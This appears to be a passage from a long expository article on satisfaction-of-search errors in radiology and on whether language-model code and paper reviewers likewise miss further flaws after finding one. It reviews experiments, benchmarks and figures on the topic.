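Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff tested this prediction in 2013 by making each found target disappear from the screen. People then missed fewer second targets than when the found one stayed visible, but they still missed a significant number. Cain and Mitroff also gave the found target a unique colour, which should have caused more misses if the target simply distracted people by catching their eye, but it caused fewer. Cain and colleagues concluded that people automatically remember a target once they have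 found it, even when it has become an ordinary distractor. Their 2014 experiments eliminated the effect by showing the display again as a separate trial without the found target.

Memory may not explain all of the benefit. People often look back at targets they have already found, and those who did this more often also missed more second targets. Removing the found target may therefore have helped partly because people could no longer spend time looking back at it.

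Attention may also lapse briefly after someone finds a target. When people watch a rapid stream of items, they often miss a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* reports a similar lapse in searches where people moved their eyes freely and at their own pace. In Adamo's analysis, accuracy fell if people looked at the second target between 135 and 405 milliseconds after detecting the first one or looking back at it. This can explain some misses on crowded displays, where the eyes may jump straight from one target to another. It explains less well why a radiologist misses a rib fracture 20 seconds after finding a nodule.

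Another of Adamo's experiments provides evidence of a longer-lasting effect. Extra shapes near a target made little difference when it was the only target, but reduced detection when people had already found another one. One interpretation is that picking a target out of clutter takes attention, and the first target has used some of it up.

Adamo also found that people who took longer to recover from the attentional blink missed more second targets, as did people who were worse at sustaining attention. The depth of the blink did not predict the misses. These correlations fit the depletion theory, but they could also reflect a general difference between attentive and inattentive people. Adamo and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness in the theory, which doesn't explain why a target would keep using resources after someone has found it. As of their 2021 review, no one had explicitly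 tested the theory in radiology.

### The attentional template theory

In the same review, Adamo and colleagues propose an answer based on the attentional template, psychologists' term for the mental representation of what a person is looking for. An experienced searcher can keep this in long-term memory, where it takes up little working memory. They suggest that finding a target brings a copy of it into working memory, and that this copy becomes the new template. (In his dissertation, Adamo had called an earlier version the Flux Capacitor theory.)

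The new template would draw attention towards similar targets, as the perceptual set theory predicts, and occupy working memory, as the depletion theory predicts. It would also fade, so people who kept searching would get better at finding further targets. People who search for longer may therefore miss less because the template has faded, and not just because they have looked at more of the image.

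A distinctive prediction of the attentional template theory is that the advantage for similar targets should shrink with time. Adamo and Schmidt (2024), in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, tested this in three behavioural experiments and one that recorded electrical activity in the brain. People looked for up to two T or L shapes. They missed the second target more often when it differed from the first, but only in searches of about a second or less. The P300, a brain response linked to recognising targets, was also weaker when the targets were dissimilar.

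These results support the theory's account of similarity, but the short duration is hard to reconcile with its account of search time. In the ghost experiment, people typically searched for several seconds after finding the easy face, and those who searched longer did better. If the template fades within about a second, it can't easily explain why someone who searches for 15 more seconds does better than someone who searches for 5. The tasks were very different, so a template might last longer in a complex scene. Still, early stopping is a simpler explanation for the effect of search time.

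### Which explanations could apply to a language model?

None of the main explanations for second-target misses depends on tiredness, and Krupinski and colleagues found that fatigue and satisfaction of search affected radiologists' reports differently. So the fact that a language model doesn't get tired is not a reason to expect it to avoid these misses.

Early stopping is the explanation that applies most easily to AI models as well as human readers. A model listing flaws could end the list too soon after a serious find, though experiments on models would have to test whether this happens. Expectation could affect when it stops. If most of the reviews in a model's training data contained one or two comments, or if its instructions asked for only a few, a short list might seem complete. A model could also become stricter about reporting further flaws after a serious one, as radiologists seem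 to have done in the digital chest experiment.

AI reviewers could plausibly have something like perceptual set too, because a model's first finding becomes part of the text that influences what it writes next. In the file-storage program, a model that has just described a missing bounds check might look for other memory errors and miss the password. An experimenter could test this by planting a second flaw that is either similar or unrelated to the first.

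The attentional blink is a poor explanation for an AI reviewer's missed flaws because it is a lapse of a few hundred milliseconds in how people process what they see, and a model reading a program has no equivalent interval. The working-memory explanation doesn't transfer directly either. People have to hold the found target in limited working memory, while a model's prompt still contains the whole program after it reports a flaw. A long discussion of the first flaw might still interfere with the search for others, but Cain and Mitroff's experiments on human memory are not evidence for that.

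Eye tracking has only a partial counterpart in AI review. If the whole program is in the prompt, the model processes line 150 whether or not it reports the password. But a reviewer that chooses which files to open may never open the one that contains the flaw, and its log will show this. It is harder to tell whether the model failed to recognise a flaw or decided to dismiss it, since there is no gaze to time. Asking the model directly about line 150 could show whether it can recognise the password as a flaw, but the question is a hint, so the answer can't prove that the model had noticed the password during the review.

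## How do earlier reports and computer marks change what radiologists find?

Smith's 1967 book also named the "alliterative" error, in which a radiologist repeats a mistake from a colleague's report, as alliteration repeats a sound. A more recent name is "satisfaction of report", which Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes as relying uncritically on a previous report, so that an error carries over from one examination to the next.

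Chotai and colleagues describe a case from 2015 in which a radiologist judged the calcium specks in a 43-year-old woman's right breast to be benign. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that the specks had slowly become more numerous and had a suspicious shape. The woman chose to have a mastectomy, and the tissue contained 4.5 cm of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. The first report may have reassured later readers, but nobody knows how they would have read the images without it.

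### How often do earlier reports mislead?

The best-known figures come from *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014), a review of delayed diagnoses at a US Army medical centre. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, which previewed the results, the review included 656 examinations in which a radiologist had missed the diagnosis. In 196 of these cases (30%), a radiologist missed it again on a later examination.

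Most of these repeated misses probably had other causes. Brady gives Kim and Mansfield's breakdown of 1,269 errors, in which satisfaction of report accounts for 6%, satisfaction of search for 22% and under-reading for 42%. Six percent is about 76 errors, far fewer than the 196 diagnoses that radiologists missed again on a later examination. An abnormality that one radiologist misses is often hard to see, so the next may miss it without any influence from the first.

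Even the 6% is uncertain, because the reviewers knew the right diagnosis when they classified each error and had to infer why a colleague had missed it. The study also included only delayed diagnoses, so it left out every case in which an earlier report had helped someone find an abnormality.

*Influence of prior radiologic information on the interpretation of radiographic examinations* (Aideyan, 1995) reports an experiment by a group that included Berbaum. In a working clinic, 35 radiologists interpreted 311 X-ray cases, first with only the information on the referral form. They then received either the patient's earlier films or the earlier written reports, and finally the other. After each step, they could revise the diagnosis and add observations.

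The earlier reports and the old films both made the radiologists more confident and usually led to more specific diagnoses. Radiologists who read the reports first made new observations in 17.3% of cases, and in 19.9% when they then saw the films. Those who saw the films first made new observations in 16.9% of cases, but in only 7.3% when they then read the reports. The films apparently contained useful information that the reports had left out.

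However, the experiment measured changes and confidence, not accuracy, so some of the new observations may have been wrong. Radiologists might also have made new observations just by looking at the same film again without new information, but the experiment didn't test this. Because every radiologist had to form an opinion before seeing a report, the results can't show what happens when the report comes first.

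### A random number from a "colleague"

To test directly whether an earlier report pulls radiologists' judgments toward it, experimenters need to control the earlier opinion. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) showed radiologists a number from 0 to 100 that a computer had picked at random, but told them it was another radiologist's estimate of the percentage chance that the next mammogram contained cancer. The radiologists gave a first estimate before seeing the mammogram and a final one after.

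In the first study, 12 radiologists judged 12 mammograms each, and their final estimates didn't distinguish cancers from normal images any better than chance. The second study tested 15 other radiologists with and without the number. The area under the ROC curve was 0.48 with the number, which is no better than guessing, and 0.71 without it.

This result may exaggerate what happens in a hospital. The radiologists could spare only a few minutes each, so Branch and colleagues pooled everyone's estimates, and some of the mammograms were on screen for just 0.2 seconds. The radiologists also gave an estimate before seeing the image, which may have committed them to that estimate. They had reason to move somewhat towards the number, since a competent colleague's opinion is evidence, but that doesn't justify ignoring the mammogram, as they seem to have done.

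Other experiments have had less consistent results. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 40 chest images twice, the second time with information about the patients' earlier normal reports and later outcomes. Their readings changed, but they had seen both an earlier verdict and evidence about whether it was right. Diagnostic Imaging also covered an experiment with simulated lesions on chest X-rays, in which information given in advance did not change board-certified readers' interpretations.

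### When earlier information helps

With an earlier image, unlike an earlier report, radiologists can examine the evidence themselves and disagree with the original conclusion. They can also see whether a suspicious spot is new. Imaging Technology News reports that 12 experienced radiologists performed significantly better on 160 screening mammograms when they could compare them with earlier ones, and that such comparisons might prevent up to 44% of unnecessary call-backs, in which healthy women return for more tests.

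The main benefit of seeing earlier mammograms seems to be fewer false positives. The review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?* includes a 2017 Korean experiment in which three radiologists found 69.4% of cancers both with and without the earlier images. But they correctly cleared 93.8% of the women without cancer when they had the earlier images, and only 85.9% when they didn't. In an older British experiment with eight radiologists, earlier images did not improve overall accuracy.

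Having earlier images may sometimes lead radiologists to miss cancers. *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* analysed readings by 612 radiologists, who did better on normal cases that came with earlier images but detected cancers better in cases without them. The two sets of cases came from different women, though, so the cancers without earlier images may simply have been easier to see.

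Information about the patient can help much more. Taylor cites a study in which a relevant clinical history raised trainees' accuracy on chest X-rays from 16% to 72%, and experienced radiologists' accuracy from 38% to 84%. A wrong history can lower accuracy by leading the reader to look for the wrong thing. Withholding all earlier information from readers would therefore prevent some errors but cause many others.

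### Marks on the image

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a medical image, and the radiologist decides whether they matter. An AI reviewer given a static analyser's notes is in much the same position.

In a British trial of a computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without its marks. On average, the marks had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they called back. But the software had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it misses one.

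Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 new cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. For nine of these, it had left the whole mammogram unmarked, and for the other 11 it had marked only harmless places. Twenty readers from the trial examined the cases with the software's marks. They missed so many cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without marks, to find out whether the cases were just difficult.

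The table shows how often each group made the right decision about calling the woman back.

| Mammograms | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The cases were difficult, but that doesn't explain the difference between the groups. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues reclassified those cases as normal, readers who had the computer's marks still caught only 33% of the cancers on unmarked mammograms, compared with 54% for readers who didn't.

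A bigger problem is that the researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with marks also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. That gap was not statistically significant, but it could mean this group was less skilled or more reluctant to call women back. Subtracting it from the other gaps would leave 16 of the 25 points for cancers on unmarked mammograms, but only four of the 13 for cancers on mammograms marked only elsewhere. The evidence that a completely unmarked image misleads readers is therefore stronger than the evidence that a mark in one place makes them miss a cancer in another.

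The experiment also did not test the radiologists' usual two-abnormality situation. When the software missed the cancer, any marks it made were on harmless places, so the experiment could not show whether knowing that one mark is correct makes a reader trust the tool more or feel satisfied with the find.

#### Less searching or more dismissing?

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways an absence of marks could cause misses. Readers may search an unmarked mammogram less carefully, or they may notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software did not mark it.

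Readers who used the software also called back fewer healthy women, which suggests a stricter threshold. On unmarked mammograms, they called back 21% of women with cancer and 6% of those without, compared with 46% and 12% for readers without the software. Using the formula for d′ given earlier, discrimination is about 0.75 with the software and 1.07 without it. If a stricter threshold were the only difference, reducing false positives from 12% to 6% would have reduced detected cancers from 46% to about 32%, not 21%. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that a stricter threshold was only part of the problem.

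Some trust in the software was reasonable. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, only one or two of the seven to 13 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. In the new set, nine of 27 did. The researchers had not told readers that the software would miss more cancers, and many didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful.

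*CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* (Ridley, 2012) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues. People with CAD spent much more time on marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely than people without it. They found more of the marked targets but fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Drew's group concluded that CAD can "engender a sense of certainty" that leads to an incomplete search, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*.

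However, marks don't always make people finish sooner. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of CT scans of the colon, in which readers looked at polyps sooner with marks but spent longer on the scans. As in the chest-film experiments, total time may not show a change in how a reader divides it.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem among people with no medical background whom they had trained to search mammograms. Correct marks improved detection, but people missed many more cancers when the software had marked the wrong place or nothing. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the software.

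### When marks help overall

The benefit of marks depends partly on how many cancers the software catches. Let c be the share it marks correctly, g the gain in detection on those cancers and l the loss on the rest. Then

net change in detection = c × g − (1 − c) × l.

If marks raise detection by 10 percentage points on the cancers the software catches and lower it by 20 points on those it misses, the software has to catch more than two-thirds of the cancers to improve detection overall. If it catches 90%, the overall gain would be 7 points, but detection would still fall by 20 points on the cancers it misses, where a human reader is most needed.

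According to AuntMinnieEurope, a later analysis of the British trial found that the average effect combined benefits and harms, which depended on how difficult the case was and how well the reader could detect cancer.

Computer marks are most promising when the software catches things that people often overlook. *Performance of computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* compared software with two independent human readers on 400 chest scans. Together, the readers detected 78.1% of the 151 findings that needed follow-up, while the software detected 96.7%. The readers missed 33 findings that the software detected, one of which proved to be lung cancer the following year. These figures don't measure how radiologists would respond to the software's marks.

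Marks can also raise detection just by making readers more willing to report something. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that the original readers had passed as normal, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 mammograms, up from 32.2% without it, but they also called back 23.9% of women without cancer, up from 16.9%. These averages give a d′, a measure of how well readers distinguish cancer from non-cancer, of about 0.5 with and without CAD, so asking the radiologists to be less strict might have produced much the same gain.

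That can still be worth having if a missed cancer is much worse than an extra test, but it differs from drawing attention to something the radiologist would not have seen. Chotai and colleagues describe what looks like an example of this second benefit. On a particularly busy day, a radiologist read a 44-year-old woman's mammogram as normal. An AI-based CAD system then marked a faint asymmetry with calcium specks in the right breast, which turned out to be an aggressive cancer.

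### Marks from the start or after an unaided reading

In concurrent reading, radiologists see the CAD marks from the start. When CAD acts as a second reader, they search the image alone first and then go back over it with the marks. Having to read each image twice may have discouraged hospitals from using CAD for lung scans, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*.

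Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested people with no training in reading mammograms. In one experiment, the computer's marks either appeared with the mammogram or always came after the participant had searched it. Participants missed fewer cancers overall when the marks came later, and false positives did not increase.

A likely explanation is that the first search happens before the marks can draw attention away from the rest of the image. Radiologists who see the marks first may never look at the area containing an unmarked cancer, while those who have already found it would have to change their minds to dismiss it.

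In another of Kunar's experiments, 20 participants could choose whether to see the marks after looking at the mammogram, and they chose to on only 34% of trials. Each condition had 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 and left the other 20 images unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 images without cancer. An unmarked image therefore had only a 2.9% chance of containing cancer, compared with 10% for all images. Participants had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring, which is partly why over-reliance is hard to avoid.

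Showing the marks only after a first search may have its own drawback, because readers who expect the software to catch whatever they miss might search less thoroughly. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, with non-experts doing a task designed to resemble breast screening. According to Kunar's summary, when people knew that marks would follow, they looked at less of the image in their first search than when they had no CAD.

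The two findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Kunar compared late marks with early ones, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared searches before late marks with searches without any marks. Suppose a reader finds 70 of 100 cancers when working alone, but only 62 when expecting marks. If the software marks 60% of the cancers, regardless of which ones the reader finds, and the reader accepts every correct mark, the second look adds about 23, for a total of 85. But the reader finds only about 25 of the 40 unmarked cancers, instead of 28. Late marks can therefore increase the total number of cancers found even though the reader finds fewer of the unmarked ones than without software.

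Telling radiologists to look unaided first may not be enough. Alberdi's readers had received that instruction in the original trial, and the researchers kept it for the new cases. But the readers had both the films and a printout with the marks, so they could largely choose which to look at first. Aideyan's method was stricter because the radiologists had to record a diagnosis before receiving the old films or reports.

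There is much less evidence about when radiologists should read earlier reports. Chotai and colleagues recommend looking at each case afresh before reading previous reports, and Taylor suggests a first look without the clinical history, then a second, more focused search. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes*, which checked diagnoses against biopsies, gives similar advice about earlier scans and adds that radiologists could note in their report when the earlier scans have changed their minds. This advice is sensible, but neither of the main experiments on earlier opinions tested it, because neither varied the order. Aideyan's radiologists all saw the image before the report, and Branch's always saw the supposed colleague's estimate before the image.

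## Do language models miss a second flaw once they have found one?

A direct test would compare how often a model reports the password in the file-storage program when the bounds check is missing and when it is present. No published study appears to have made this comparison, though a few have varied the number of flaws in other ways.

The password would have to stay in the same place, because a flaw's position alone affects whether models catch it. In tests on financial documents, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models caught errors least often in the middle third of the text. Inserting several pages of code to add a flaw would therefore change the password's relative position as well as the number of flaws.

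### Files with one to nine flaws

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, came closest to a direct test. They took source files from GitHub and had the language model Qwen2.5-32B rewrite them to include one, three, five or nine security flaws. Five models, including Qwen2.5-32B, then received each file with a list of 25 common types of weakness and had to name every type present. The table shows the share of planted flaws that three of the models named.

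| Model and language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, C | 94.4% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, C | 89.9% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, C | 70.2% | 23.6% | 21.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Python | 51.1% | 40.1% | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | 55.3% | 37.7% | 47.9% | 50.4% |

In the C files, all five models named a smaller share of the flaws as the number of flaws in a file rose. Pushkar and colleagues describe this as "giving up" after a few finds. But Llama didn't stop at one. The average number of flaws it named correctly grew from 0.9 to 1.9, 2.7 and 4.2 as the files contained more of them. Qwen2.5-32B behaved more like a reviewer that stops, naming an average of 0.7 flaws whether the file had one or three, and only 1.3 when it had nine.

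The falling percentages still can't show that finding one flaw made a model miss another, because the files with more flaws also had different flaws. Suppose a model always finds 95% of memory errors and 45% of logic errors. If the one-flaw files contain only memory errors, and the three-flaw files contain one memory error and two logic errors, its recall will drop from 95% to 62% even though no flaw affects the detection of any other. Llama's recall in C dropped by almost exactly this much.

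Some of the flaws may have been missing from the files. Pushkar and colleagues asked a model to insert up to nine flaws in one rewrite, and they don't describe checking that it inserted them all. If it had inserted only five of nine, a reviewer that found every flaw present would have scored 56%. The results suggest that the files differed greatly from one another. Llama named all nine flaws in 5.1% of the nine-flaw C files, but a model with an independent 46% chance of finding each flaw would do this in only 0.1% of them.

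Almost everything the models named matched a planted flaw, which is also surprising because nobody had checked the original GitHub files for flaws of their own. With hardly any false positives to compare, the experiment can't show whether a model has become stricter about reporting flaws or worse at detecting them.

The Python results don't fit the simple explanation that models stop looking once they find a flaw. Recall fell as the number of flaws went from one to three, but then rose, and Llama did better with nine flaws than with one. The Python figures for another model, Mistral, are identical to its C figures, which looks like a copying error. The study is good evidence that these models, which are now old, often returned incomplete lists of flaws, but weak evidence about why.

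Researchers can also look at reviews that happen to contain other findings. *Learning Strategies to Break Judges* (2026) found that reviews of mathematical proofs that missed a planted error did not consistently list more other errors than reviews that caught it. This doesn't rule out an effect, because thorough reviews tend to find more errors of every kind, including the planted one. As with the strong and weak readers in the radiology example, combining thorough and careless reviews could hide a drop in detection that affects both.

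### Citations with more than one defect

Extra defects can make it easier to detect that something is wrong. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that check whether the references in a scientific paper are genuine. They counted the defects in each false reference, such as a title that doesn't exist or a list of authors that doesn't match the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 87.7% of references with one defect and 95.2% of those with several. For a rule-based tool, the figures were 74.7% and 100%.

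This is to be expected when one defect is enough for a flag. If a model had an independent 87.7% chance of noticing each defect, it would flag 98.5% of references with two. Sonnet's figure is a little lower, but that isn't evidence that noticing one defect kept it from noticing another, because the references came from different sources. Of the false references from real papers, 79% had several defects, compared with only 13% of those the researchers made by altering genuine ones.

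HALLMARK records only whether the tool flagged the reference, not which defects it detected. If a reference has a wrong digital identifier and a wrong author list, a tool that detects only the wrong identifier gets full credit. The writer may then correct the identifier and leave the wrong authors in the paper. So Sonnet could have missed most of the additional defects despite the improvement from 87.7% to 95.2%.

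### Defects that disappear in later rounds

In code review, the first flaw was often found in an earlier round. A programmer submits a change, a reviewer comments, and the programmer revises the change. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a test built from 2,269 real review tasks of this kind. In each round, the model receives the current code changes and the discussion so far. It must identify the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

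The models did worse as the number of rounds increased. Zheng and colleagues examined the errors and found that models forgot defects from earlier rounds and confused old problems with resolved or newly introduced ones. The models were also less likely to report defects that were subtle or required more understanding of the code.

This resembles satisfaction of search, but the radiologist who finds a nodule then misses a fracture that nobody has mentioned. In MCR-Bench, a human reviewer has already raised the older defect, and the model loses track of it while reviewing a later version. The problem may be poor record-keeping rather than poor searching. In the file-storage program, the equivalent would be a reviewer who reported the password in round one but left it out of round three, although it was still on line 150.

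The later rounds also have more text and a more complicated history. To test whether new defects cause the model to omit old ones, an experimenter would have to give it the same discussion and code with and without the new defect. MCR-Bench has no such pairs. It does show a practical risk, since a shrinking list of open defects can look like progress when the model has only omitted some that are still open.

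### Making a list is harder than judging its items

A model may recognise a flaw when asked about it but still leave it out of a list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, studied this difference using words rather than flaws. They showed models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter." In one task, the model judged whether a particular word fitted the rule. In the other, it listed all the words that did.

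Chen and colleagues scored both tasks with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so even the larger models were worse at listing than at judging.

The way a model writes a list helps to explain the gap. If the items are e₁ to eₖ, the probability that the model produces exactly that list, in that order, is

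P(list) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × … × P(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × P(stop | e₁, …, eₖ).

Each probability also depends on the task and the words shown. The last term is the chance that the model ends the list after item k. A model writing a list has to decide after every item whether to stop, which a model judging one word at a time never has to do. If a serious finding makes stopping more likely, the model will leave out more of the remaining items, even if it could judge each one correctly.

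However, stopping explains only part of the gap. The models also had to handle all the words in one answer, and the smallest often wrote words that weren't on the list. Chen and colleagues closed some of the gap with a checkbox format. They also tested the models without letting them reason first. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap on the word task from 0.259 to 0.008, so a current reviewer that reasons before answering may have little trouble with such lists.

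In a security review, no short rule defines everything that could be wrong with a program. The same is true of writing tests for code, where reasoning helped the models less reliably. It reduced the gap for a Claude Opus model from 0.274 to 0.096 but brought no improvement for GPT-5.1.

#### Wrong entries and missing entries

Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes in answer keys and asked models to check the keys. The models caught a wrong extra entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. After subtracting how often the models objected to keys with no mistakes, detection was about 30% for extra entries and 9% for missing ones, and the 9% was not clearly different from zero. Missing entries are probably harder to catch because the model has to work out what the key should have contained, whereas an extra entry is there to examine.

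This matters when one AI reviewer checks another's findings. If the first report includes the missing bounds check and a mistaken complaint about line 90, the checker can test both claims against the code, but nothing in the report points to the password. A coordinator like Cloudflare's can therefore improve precision much more easily than recall.

The missing bounds check is an omission, whereas the password is written in plain view on line 150. If Chen's finding carried over to program code, the missing bounds check would be harder to spot than the password.

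### Reviewers that need only one flaw

Some reviewers miss later flaws because their task is complete once they find one, as in a pass-or-fail check. In the AutoMonitor-Bench test by Yang and colleagues, a monitor that noticed two acts of misbehaviour in a solution would score no higher than one that noticed only the first.

An agent can also stop early while gathering evidence. Kim and colleagues let some models look up references in several databases and told them to compare the results, but the models tended to flag a reference as soon as a search of one database didn't find it. Here, stopping early mainly caused false positives, because a genuine paper may be missing from one database.

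Kim and colleagues then applied fixed rules to lookups in three of these databases. Flagging a reference if any lookup failed caught 83.5% of the false references but also flagged 72.9% of the genuine ones. Requiring all three to fail reduced these figures to 25.1% and 4.9%. A reviewer that stops early can therefore accept weak evidence for one flaw and leave others unexamined.

#### Data that record only the first mistake

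Many researchers train and test AI reviewers on step-by-step solutions. PRM800K, OpenAI's large set of solutions to mathematics problems, has labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. ProcessBench tests whether models can find the earliest wrong step in mathematical reasoning.

There is a good reason for this. Once a solution contains a mistake, it may be unclear whether a later step is wrong in itself or only follows from the earlier one. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, give this reason in a study of agents that operate mobile phones. If eᵢ is 1 when action i fails to advance the task and 0 otherwise, they define the first error as

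t = min{i : eᵢ = 1}.

They treat everything after t as an attempt to recover, because the agent's own mistake has changed the state it is acting from. An agent that opens the wrong app and then presses the wrong button there has one recorded error. This suits a study of recovery, but it doesn't count the later errors that a reviewer could have missed.

A formal monitor's verdict can stay fixed after the first violation for a different reason. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe a system called TRAC, in which a language model labels the events in an agent's record and a separate program checks them against a rule written in temporal logic. The verdict is "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet decided". If the rule is "always stop at red lights" and the agent drives through one, nothing it does afterwards can make the rule true of the whole journey.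 The verdict therefore stays at "violated" unless someone resets the monitor, however many more red lights the agent drives through.

#### A proof with two mistakes

The differences are easiest to see in a short proof with two unrelated mistakes. The claim is that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 6, which is true. The proof goes as follows:

1. At least one of the three numbers is even, so the product is divisible by 2.
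2. Exactly two of the three numbers are divisible by 3.
3. The product is therefore divisible by 3.
4. Any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 12.
5. The product is therefore divisible by 12, and so by 6.

Step 2 is wrong because exactly one of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3. Correcting it would not fix step 4, which is wrong because 6 is divisible by both 2 and 3 but not by 12.

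| Format | What it records for this proof |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail verdict | Fail |
| Earliest error, as in ProcessBench | Step 2 |
| Labels up to the first mistake, as in PRM800K | Step 1 right, step 2 wrong, no labels for steps 3 to 5 |
| First error and recovery, as in AndroidFlux | Error at step 2, with steps 3 to 5 treated as recovery |
| Monitor with the rule "every step is valid," as in TRAC | Undecided after step 1, violated from step 2 onwards |
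| Full list of errors | Steps 2 and 4 |

Only the full list shows whether the reviewer noticed the mistake in step 4. Under the other formats, a reviewer that found both mistakes gets the same result as one that stopped reading after step 2. A reviewer that missed the mistake in step 2 but noticed the one in step 4 would be marked correct on the pass-or-fail test but wrong on the earliest-error test.

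Reporting only the earliest error is not a problem if someone corrects step 2 and runs the review again, since the earliest error is then step 4. It becomes a problem when people treat one location as the whole report. It could also affect training, because a model that learns from thousands of solutions with no labels after the first mistake gets no practice in finding the next one. The model might then stop at the first mistake in open-ended reviews too, but the formats alone are not evidence that it does.

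A narrow instruction can also end the search. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes giving a model a specific target as "a deliberately induced satisfaction of search," because the model stops after finding what it was asked for. This use of the term is broader than the radiologists' because it doesn't require an earlier find. A model asked only about memory errors may leave out the password even if the program has no memory errors.

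### Three causes of a short list

When a report includes the bounds check but not the password, the model may have stopped looking, seen the password and left it out, or been unable to recognise it as a flaw. The first two possibilities resemble the explanations for satisfaction of search. A model that can't recognise the flaw would also have missed it in a program with no other flaws.

#### The model could not detect the flaw

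Language models miss many flaws simply because they can't detect them. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert one serious error into each of 713 copies of machine-learning papers. Five leading models of 2025 then had to pick out the passages most likely to contain an error. The table shows how often the planted error was among a model's top three or top ten choices.

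| Model | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

The best model missed the planted error about 60% of the time even with ten choices, so a similar miss rate for second flaws would not by itself suggest that the first flaw caused the misses.

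But each FLAWS paper probably contained other errors besides the planted one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker that found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. When the checker examined 60 published AI papers, human researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported, an average of more than four per paper, though many were minor. A model that misses the planted error in a real paper may have found several genuine ones first, so FLAWS can't provide the single-flaw condition that a direct test requires.

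Results for newer models depend heavily on the task. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 models judged pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, although some rejected more than half of the correct ones. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents had to search whole software projects for bugs. The best agent found only 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed.

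Most of the bugs that agents in PROBE reported were real but weren't on the reference list of bugs the maintainers had fixed. An agent that matched one bug on the list may have found ten others. Its recall could be low because its ability is limited, because it spent its effort on those ten, or because it judged different bugs to be important. Recall alone can't distinguish these explanations.

#### The model saw the flaw and left it out

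The evidence for this cause is better because some systems keep notes. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer for scientific papers that logs claims, questions and doubts as it reads, then writes its review from the log. In a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, its reviews mentioned the error 27% of the time, more often than those of any other system tested.

The researchers then examined 150 misses, 50 for each of three kinds of planted error. In 44% of the misses involving errors in a paper's conclusions, the problem appeared in the log, but the final review prioritized other weaknesses. In one example, the log included a note that a conclusion overstated the results, but the review listed only missing comparisons and too few supporting experiments.

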